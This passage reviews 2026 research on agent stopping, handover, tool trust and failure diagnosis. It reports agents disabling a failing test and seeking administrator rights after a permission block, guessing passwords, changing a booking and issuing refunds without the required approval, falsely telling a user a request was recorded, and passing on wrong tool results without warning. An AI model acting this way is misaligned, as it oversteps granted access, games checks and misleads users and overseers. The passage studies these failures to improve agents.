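Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. When a source was failing, it answered 69 of 100 questions. The rule would have stopped it on 65 questions, and on 29 of those it used up its whole budget when the rule was not enforced. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with a failing source from 40% to 51%, but its average gain over all six patterns was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

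With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions whose source was failing, up from 11%. But it also answered too early more often. When the source was going to recover after two failures, the model answered 47% of the questions before any real result arrived, compared with 2% without reasoning. Its average success rate across four failure patterns still rose from 46.4% to 54.0%, because late answers had been the bigger problem.

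Reinforcement learning on search tasks didn't teach Search-R1 when to give up on a failing source either. With such a source, it answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole search budget on 45%. It was no more likely to stop when the source had been failing for longer. It also wrongly labeled 89% of real results useless.

The main pattern held on 300 new questions and on FEVER claims. The rule helped more on FEVER, raising success by 13 to 20 points, but a random guess there is right half the time. With harder failures, such as paragraphs on the right topic that lacked the answer, the four open models still stopped on at most 23% of questions after judging results useless five times. All of these failures were simulated, and most of the models were small. Real sources also return partial or outdated results, which an agent may not recognize as useless.

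### Handing over to a person

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in coding agents. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 repair tasks that agents can normally attempt and adds one of twelve obstacles, such as a source folder the agent isn't allowed to edit. Some obstacles clear if the agent tries again, while others need outside help. For each run, the researchers marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know which response was right.

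When only outside help could solve the problem, agents on average had enough evidence to recognize this after 7.5 steps, but then made 38.9 more calls. In 34.0% of the runs, they used up the whole budget of 80 steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had seen by step 5 that its edit had failed, that the system administrator owned the folder and that it couldn't change the permissions. It went on to seek administrator rights and disable the failing test.

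Adding a tool for handing the task over to a person cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, and reduced the number of calls made after there was sufficient evidence to 17.5. The share of runs with unsafe requests after that point, such as guessing passwords, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Even without this tool, the agents could end a task honestly by marking their work as unverified. The tool came with instructions on when to use it, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

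The effect depended on the model. The rate of exhausted budgets fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely exhausted its budget, but it handed over only 19.7% of the tasks that needed help and usually submitted unverified work instead. The tool also led to some premature handovers. In ten runs, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra, the model gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

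For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the researchers added a monitor to the harness that responded to a particular combination of errors. The monitor reminded the model to review what work it could still do and gave it a partly completed request for help. In a separate set of tasks, handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the obstacle, and the share of tasks completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

This is a better result than Zhang and colleagues got from showing agents a count. One likely reason is that coding agents receive explicit errors, such as "permission denied", while a broken search index returns ordinary-looking text. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) examines search tools that predict when their results won't help and withhold them. Whether the agent then abstains depends on the wording of the refusal message.

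A handover also has to be useful to the person who receives it. According to a judge model, almost every request described the obstacle fully, but 35.7% left out some of the agent's progress. If the contract store fails, the kettle agent should report that it has identified the K40, Norvik and the recall date, and that only the prices are missing.

### Learning when to retry, switch or stop

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents choose between retrying, switching tools and giving up. It added faults such as timeouts, expired logins and silently altered data to customer-service and function-calling tasks. Success rates fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The test was severe, since each call that wasn't already blocked had a 40% chance of a fault.

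One remedy gives the model a summary of earlier runs. For each tool and type of error, the summary estimates how often the agent recovered and lists alternative tools and rules for retrying. This is the Bayesian update from the start of the section, with measured rates instead of assumed ones. For Qwen3-4B, the summary raised the success rate with faulty tools from 20.1% to 36.9%. Reinforcement learning on tasks with faults raised that rate to 26.4% without the summary and 40.8% with it. Success with working tools stayed at about 64%.

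These scores cover only tasks that the agent could still complete. The underlying benchmarks give no credit for correctly giving up, so the results provide little evidence about whether the agents learned to stop when a task was impossible.

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) also trains on errors. When a call fails, the method adds simulated feedback and has the model attempt several recoveries, which become training examples. It improved Qwen3-8B's error recovery by 5.7%.

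### A working source with nothing new to offer

Long runs of useless results can also come from a source that works. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, followed seven research agents step by step. The agents found most of their evidence early, then retrieved more and more documents they had already seen. Their later queries were too similar to the earlier ones to count as independent tests of the source. The agents needed a different query, and a rule that made them abandon the source while it still held relevant documents would have been a mistake.

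The researchers added a supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which watched for such runs. Its main signal was the share of results that the agent hadn't seen before:

novelty = new documents in this search / all documents in this search

If an agent searches for "Norvik price increase" and gets five documents, four of which it has already seen, the novelty is 0.2. The supervisor also considered how much the latest query differed from the previous one and which parts of the question still lacked evidence. It could let the agent continue, write a very different query for it, or tell it to answer.

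On BrowseComp-Plus, adding the supervisor cut searches by an average of 14 per question and raised accuracy by about 3 points. Almost half of the reduction came from one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, whose searches fell from 78 to 34 while its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 47.9%. An agent that tended to stop too early searched more with the supervisor.

Some of the improvement may come from a capable model writing queries for weaker ones. The plain ReAct agent, which already ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 10 fewer searches with the supervisor, and its accuracy rose from 35.7% to 39.1%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. The supervisor also used human-written criteria for each question, which an ordinary user wouldn't supply, but removing them changed the accuracy of the four agents tested by no more than two points.

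### Trusting a source that returns wrong answers

A rule that counts useless results can't detect a source whose errors look useful. If the contract store returns an outdated Norvik price list, the kettle agent will probably accept it, and the count will stay at zero.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents accept such errors. They altered the output of three tools and tested 14 models. In web search results, they replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. They also put false claims into summaries written by a second model and changed the numbers a code tool returned.

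| Tool | Used the wrong content in the answer (%) | Did so although the model knew the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The last column covers questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. On a smaller set of search questions, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, used the wrong answer about half the time.

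Facts change, so it often makes sense for a model to use a search result over its own memory, and the figures for web search partly reflect this. But models gave up correct answers more than half the time even on facts that never change. All 14 could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to a monkey named Albert II when given altered search results. The code results are also hard to defend, since the tasks were single calculations and the models could do 85% of them unaided.

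Here too, agents detected problems without acting on them. When two Qwen models passed on a wrong number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used wrong search or code results included a warning to the user.

Telling agents to check suspicious results with further tool calls lowered the use of wrong content from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced it slightly more for search, to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy on correct results by 3 points. Training on examples of resisting false results gave small or inconsistent gains.

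A second search helps only if it finds independent evidence. In these tests, each question had one planted answer, so searching again was likely to return the same error. If the kettle agent has access to a recent Norvik invoice, it would do better to compare the price list with that than to search the same store again.

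## Finding the step that caused a failure

An agent that accepts an outdated price list gives a wrong answer, but it could give the same answer after using another supplier's contract or making an arithmetic mistake, so the answer alone doesn't show the cause. To fix the agent, a developer has to find the step where the error began, which is often earlier than the step where it becomes visible.

Suppose the kettle agent's first query covers the wrong year and returns the T20 toaster. The agent then calls the right tools and finds the toaster's supplier, recall date and prices. Each of these calls looks correct when checked against the step before, because "T20" is already in the context. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to compare the first query with the question.

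### Answers, calls, trajectories and end states

A developer can score an agent's work at four points, and each score misses something.

| What to score | Result in the toaster case | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Wrong | The cause of an error, and lucky guesses |
| Each call | All valid | A valid call that looks up the wrong thing |
| The whole trajectory | Wrong year in the first query | Errors that the reader overlooks |
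| The records the agent leaves behind | Unchanged, as they should be | Every error in a task that only reads data |

Separate scores for each stage, like those in DSABench, show whether an agent failed while choosing sources or while querying them, but not which step caused the failure.

The last row matters once an agent can change records. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveler asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent checks the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty.

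ThinkingBox runs agents on tasks like this and inspects the records afterwards. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks, which cover retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal company support. A simulated user supplies details when the agent asks for them, and every run starts from the same records. As in DSABench, a run has to pass every check, so one missing or unwanted change fails it. The agent gets credit for any sequence of calls that produces the right records.

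The checks also catch agents that do too much. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, company policy requires a manager's approval before an agent can switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Qwen3.8-27B made the switch without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and marked the ticket as solved. The tools accepted these changes, so a test of whether the calls were valid would have missed the violation.

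An agent can also reach the right end state improperly, for example by opening another customer's private file on the way. *Willful Disobedience* warns that benchmarks based only on outcomes can miss unsafe tool use, and presents a tool for checking trajectories against the rules in an agent's prompt.

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models by their most prominent symptom. On average, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. In another 10.3%, the agent changed a record successfully but left it in the wrong state. The share of these wrong-state failures varied widely between models. They made up 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures (about 0.7% of all its runs) and 27.8% of o3-pro's (about 22% of all its runs).

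Each failed run gets only one label, and Li and colleagues caution that this label is not necessarily the cause of the failure. If an agent fails to find a customer at step 3, then guesses the customer number and refunds the wrong person at step 9, one label can't describe both errors.

### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

An agent that fails a task may succeed on a rerun, so a single run is weak evidence about the agent. Two measures summarize repeated runs. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and Majority@*k* is the share on which more than half succeed.

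| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Counts for Pass@3 | Counts for Majority@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| B | Right | Wrong | Right | Yes | Yes |
| C | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Yes | No |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No | No |

Here Pass@3 is 75% and Majority@3 is 50%. With three runs, the gap is the share of tasks on which exactly one run succeeds. If every run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

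Pass@3 − Majority@3 = 3*p*(1 − *p*)²

The gap is largest at *p* = 1/3, where Pass@3 is 70% and Majority@3 is 26%. It shrinks toward zero for agents that almost always or almost never succeed, so a small gap alone isn't a sign of quality.

Pass@*k* is the useful figure when someone can easily check answers, such as when a programmer runs a test suite on each attempt. An employee who asks about Norvik's prices can't tell which of three answers is right, so Majority@*k* is more relevant.

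ThinkingBox applies an even stricter standard by counting only the tasks on which all 20 runs succeed. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but in all 20 runs on only 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.53%. Their average success rates were much closer, at 51.70% for Qwen3.8-27B and 66.50% for Claude Opus 5.

### How ReAct agents diagnosed IT incidents

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, followed ReAct agents through tasks from ITBench, a benchmark of faults in computer systems. When an online shop's checkout fails, for instance, many components raise alerts, and the agent has to work out which one caused the incident. It has recorded alerts, logs, measurements and configuration changes, as well as a map of which components depend on which others.

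In the main comparison, each agent attempted 35 incidents three times. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a Pass@3 of 89% and a Majority@3 of 74%, and diagnosed 51% of the incidents correctly in all three runs. Across the models tested, the gap between Pass@3 and Majority@3 ranged from 14 points for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 to 32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though GPT-5.1 scored only 22.9% and 8.6%.

To locate the failures, Jha and colleagues tracked how far each agent got with the component that had really caused the incident. There were five possible outcomes:

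1. The component never appeared in anything the agent read.
2. It appeared, but the agent never examined it.
3. The agent examined it but didn't identify it as a cause.
4. The agent identified it as a cause but left it out of the final diagnosis.
5. The final diagnosis named it.

A substantial share of the failures had the first outcome, even though the dependency map linked the component to the alerts. The researchers also classified the supporting evidence as never fetched, fetched but ignored, or used. Agents often failed to fetch it and seldom ignored it once they had it. Jha and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is discovery rather than reasoning, but the two overlap, because deciding which component to examine next also takes reasoning.

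The order in which an agent examined components also affected its diagnosis. When the researchers rearranged investigations to follow the path from the symptoms to the true cause, without adding information, Majority@*k* rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. If these are relative gains, even the largest could be small in absolute terms, since a 70% gain on a score of 8.6% gives 14.6%. The new order also depended on knowing the true cause, and placing that cause at the end of a direct path is a hint. The experiment shows that these models can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, but an ordinary agent cannot find the ideal order in advance.

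### Abandoned plans and repeated calls

Agents often abandoned the plans they had written. Both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in more than half of cases. Jha and colleagues give three reasons: new evidence can make a step obsolete without the agent updating the plan, a long context can make the agent lose track of earlier steps, and the agent may settle on a cause before finishing its checks.

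Dropping a planned step that is no longer needed can be sensible, so the rate of abandoned plans isn't an error rate. If the kettle agent planned to search the web for the recall date but found the regulator's notice attached to a contract, it should skip the search. Skipping the search because the price increase already looked like an answer would be a mistake.

About 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's calls repeated an earlier one. Most of the repeats were failed calls that the agent sent again without correcting the arguments. Rechecking old data can help when new evidence has changed its meaning, but Jha and colleagues found no case where this helped.

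Repetition was also a poor sign of failure. For Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed trajectories and 59% of successful ones. The label "incorrect verification" separated the two groups much better, appearing in 66% of failed trajectories and 14% of successful ones. But it means that the agent approved a wrong result, which is true of almost any run that confidently ends in a wrong answer, so it gives little help in finding the cause.

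### The argument against the loop

Jha and colleagues blame the design of the ReAct loop for many of these failures. Their argument has four steps:

- In a diagnosis, new evidence can change the meaning of old evidence, so the agent has to revise earlier conclusions.
- A ReAct agent stores its conclusions only as text in a growing context, with no separate record of what it currently believes or still has to examine.
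- One model must therefore interpret the evidence, keep track of the search and write correct tool calls, all at once.
- Mistakes in tracking and tool calls use up context and leave evidence undiscovered, which makes the reasoning worse.

They conclude that ordinary code should do the tracking. In their system, Explanations over Graphs (EoG), a deterministic component manages the investigation and calls the model only to judge one part of the system at a time:

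1. The code makes a list of components to examine, starting with those that raised alerts.
2. It takes one component from the list and collects its logs, measurements, recent changes and neighbors.
3. The model labels the component as healthy, a symptom, an origin of the fault or undecided, and may suggest others to examine.
4. If the label has changed, the code informs the neighboring components and puts them back on the list.
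5. When the list is empty or the budget runs out, the code selects the origins that no other origin explains.

A component whose label keeps changing becomes "undecided", which prevents an endless exchange of messages.

The paper's example is a flash sale that sends too many requests through a chain of services until the database runs out of memory. The model first labels the database as the origin, because a memory failure is a common root cause. When the code returns to the database with traffic data, the model relabels it as a symptom because requests are 30% above normal. The investigation then moves back up the chain to the sale. An operator who acted on the first diagnosis would have restarted the database, and its memory would have filled up again.

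### What moving the tracking into code achieved

The next table compares the two designs with the same four models. Scores are F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly named causes.

| Model | ReAct, Pass@3 | ReAct, Majority@3 | EoG, Pass@3 | EoG, Majority@3 | ReAct input (thousand tokens) | EoG input (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 | 79.4 | 230 | 1,751 |
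| GPT-5.1 | 22.9 | 8.6 | 88.9 | 86.1 | 779 | 1,837 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.6 | 28.6 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 1,021 | 2,641 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6 | 74.3 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 5,376 | 3,390 |

EoG raised every score and nearly closed the gap between Pass@3 and Majority@3. Jha and colleagues report a sevenfold average gain in Majority@3, which is the mean of four ratios ranging from 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 13.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. The average therefore mainly reflects how badly two models did in the plain loop.

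The spread in scores among models also weakens the claim that the loop is at fault. All four models ran the same loop with the same tools, yet their Majority@3 scores ranged from 5.7 to 74.3. The scores rise with the amount of text the agents read. GPT-OSS-120B read less than a twentieth as much as Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that the weaker agents stopped investigating far too soon. A check against stopping early might have recovered some of the lost points within the ordinary loop, but the paper doesn't test this.

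Another experiment removed the messages that prompt the model to revise a label. GPT-5.1 still found the right cause in a majority of runs for 82.9% of incidents, compared with 88.6% for the full system and 11.4% for ReAct. Most of the gain over ReAct therefore came from orderly exploration and well-prepared evidence. Revising beliefs, which is central to the argument against the ReAct loop, added about six points for GPT-5.1 and more for weaker models.

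EoG's prompts also contain expert advice, such as treating a configuration change just before an alert as a prime suspect. The ReAct prompt also gives advice on method, but the prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the tracking into code.

Jha and colleagues instructed ReAct agents to follow EoG's procedure themselves. Majority@3 recall fell to 2.9% for GPT-5.1 and to zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. They take this as evidence that the models can't handle the tracking and the reasoning together.

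The Gemini result looks suspicious, though. Its Pass@3 was 71.4%, so it succeeded at least once on about 25 of the 35 incidents, but it never succeeded more than once in three runs on the same incident. If the runs had been independent, at least 27% of the incidents, or about nine, should have had two or more successes. Having none is very unlikely by chance. One possible explanation is a technical fault that affected most of the runs, in which case the result is weak evidence about the model's ability to keep track.

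EoG also needs a dependency map. Commercial monitoring products build such maps for cloud systems, and EoG can add missing links it finds in the data. It still assumes that the relevant data exist, that the model judges each component correctly and that some path leads from the alerts to the cause. A developer could map the kettle agent's three sources by noting that the supplier search needs a product name and the price comparison needs a recall date, but nobody can map the open web this way before a search begins.

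### VReAct, a related design

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) also moves control out of the model. It proposes that ordinary code, sometimes with a second call to a model, should check the plan, each step and the final answer. A rejection identifies which of these failed, and the agent redoes only that part or declines to answer.

One of their failed runs shows why checking single steps isn't enough. The question was about a navigator who explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found that the birthplace was Guadalajara, but its plan was then to find a navigator whose name was associated with that region. The agent named the wrong man, and the next step built on the mistake. Every result passed the checks because it had the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. The fault was in the plan, and the pilot had no check for whether the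 plan's parts fitted together.

The pilot provides almost no evidence that the design works. It tested one model with 8 billion parameters on five questions, in two passes. The plain loop answered none correctly, while a version with checks and no planner answered "eight of ten". That version's second pass reproduced the first exactly, so the eight correct answers are four questions counted twice. A version with a planner reportedly also gave identical results in both passes, but this is inconsistent with its total of one correct answer in ten, because two identical passes would give an even number. The checked versions also intercepted repeated calls and shortened long results, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that these measures alone might explain the improvement.

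### Can a model find the critical step?

Reading long trajectories takes people a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate it. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by eight open models on difficult search questions. The runs averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. An annotator marked the critical step, the earliest decision that established the failure. Correcting that step should remove the fault and allow a competent agent to reach the right answer. In the toaster example, the critical step is the query with the wrong year.

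The annotators also assigned one cause to each failure.

| Cause | Example with the kettle agent | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled candidates | Settles on one product without comparing it with another good match | 27.2 |
| Gap in the search | Never looks for amendments to the price list | 22.8 |
| Ignored requirement | Accepts a product that wasn't the best seller | 19.1 |
| Unverified source | Takes the recall date from a search extract without opening the notice | 16.5 |
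| Fact attached to the wrong thing | Reports another supplier's price as Norvik's | 11.3 |
| Unsupported answer | Guesses the recall date | 3.0 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that most failures aren't retrieval failures, which seems to contradict Jha and colleagues and the finding that retrieval gaps caused about half or more of six search agents' errors. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of a retrieval failure. If an agent settles on the wrong product and therefore never searches for the right one, Liang and colleagues count the error as mishandling candidates, but the agent has also failed to retrieve the evidence. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of their failed runs. In the rest, the agent may never have retrieved the answer, whatever its original mistake.

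The proportions also depend on how much an agent searches. The median number of tool calls per failed run ranged from 5 to 75 across agents. Gaps in the search accounted for 29% to 33% of failures among agents that searched little and 16% to 19% among those that searched a lot. The heavy searchers failed more often by mishandling candidates or ignoring requirements.

The agents made an average of 16.7 tool calls after the decisive error. Across all the runs, 45.4% of calls came after that error. A reliable auditor that worked during the run could prevent many of these later calls.

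### How accurate the auditors were

SearchAuditor runs three separate audits on the same trajectory. One reads it as a whole, one works backward from requirements that the evidence doesn't support, and one works forward through the agent's decisions. Another model call examines the text around each step the audits propose and picks one of those steps, and a final call writes instructions for repairing the run. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5, the best of three models tested in this role.

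| Measure | One reading of the full trajectory (%) | SearchAuditor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact critical step | 38.3 | 44.9 |
| Step within the range the annotator accepted | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Correct cause | 52.0 | 54.8 |
| Acceptable step and correct cause | 32.9 | 38.1 |
| Acceptable step, correct cause and adequate repair | 26.6 | 32.3 |

An auditor at this level can suggest where a developer should look first, but the developer still has to check the suggestion. The auditor is wrong about the exact step more than half the time, and the accepted ranges cover only 4.3 messages on average.

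Only one person labeled each run, so there is no measure of how often two people would choose the same step. The annotators also started from suggestions by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have influenced them. They left out runs in which several errors mattered about equally, as well as runs whose failure they couldn't explain from the trajectory. Accuracy on an unfiltered set of failures would probably be lower.

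Liang and colleagues tested the diagnoses more directly by restarting 213 failed runs of Kimi K2.6 on new questions. In each run, the agent kept its history up to the proposed critical step, received the repair instructions and continued from there. This corrected 37 runs, while starting again from scratch corrected 20 and inserting a general hint to reconsider at the same step corrected 12. Finding the right step is therefore not enough, because an agent that keeps its old context tends to repeat its mistake unless it gets specific instructions.

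The gain in overall accuracy, from 34.0% to 45.1%, depends on already knowing which runs failed. The auditor is always told that the answer is wrong, so it can't be used to check new answers. One audit with GPT-5.5 also takes about 276,000 input tokens. The fairest comparison would be with as many fresh attempts as the same money could buy, but the experiment allowed only one fresh attempt.

### Which failures recur across benchmarks

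Two broader studies help to separate common failures from the peculiarities of one test. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, reports a reading by hand of 900 trajectories from Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. The tasks involved files, spreadsheets and databases. Roig identifies four patterns:

- acting before checking, such as guessing a database's column names
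- replacing something missing with a plausible substitute
- drawing wrong conclusions from irrelevant data in the context
- breaking down under load, with malformed calls, endless repetition and inconsistent recovery from errors

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines 27 papers that cover 19 benchmarks. It merges more than sixty named kinds of error into six groups: faulty tool calls, failures to satisfy several constraints together, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions, and flaws in the benchmarks themselves. It also finds that leading models have become consistently good at choosing a function in a single turn, and that most of the remaining errors occur in longer tasks.

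Three failures appear in several of these studies despite their different methods. The best supported is poor recovery from a failed call, which is the main symptom in ThinkingBox, accounts for most of the repetition that Jha and colleagues observed, and belongs to Roig's fourth pattern. Agents also commit to unchecked assumptions, such as a guessed column name or the first plausible cause of an incident. Finally, they lose track of requirements during long tasks. This includes the ignored requirements in Liang and colleagues' runs and the failures with several constraints that Albayaydh and colleagues describe.

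The percentages from these studies can't be combined or ranked. Liang and colleagues label the earliest cause of a failure, ThinkingBox labels its most prominent symptom, and Jha and colleagues allow several labels per trajectory. Suppose the kettle agent guesses a column name, gets an error, repeats the query and then answers from memory. Roig's scheme would count the guess as acting before checking. In ThinkingBox, the same run would probably count as a failure to recover from a tool error, and Jha and colleagues could also count the repeated query.

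Merging categories can hide differences that matter for repairs. Albayaydh and colleagues group invented function names with wrong numbers of calls, although a harness can easily catch only the invented names. They also match agents' failures to verify their own work with a group about unreliable benchmarks. They cite the overlap among independent studies as support for their six groups, but they decided themselves which categories overlapped and acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently.
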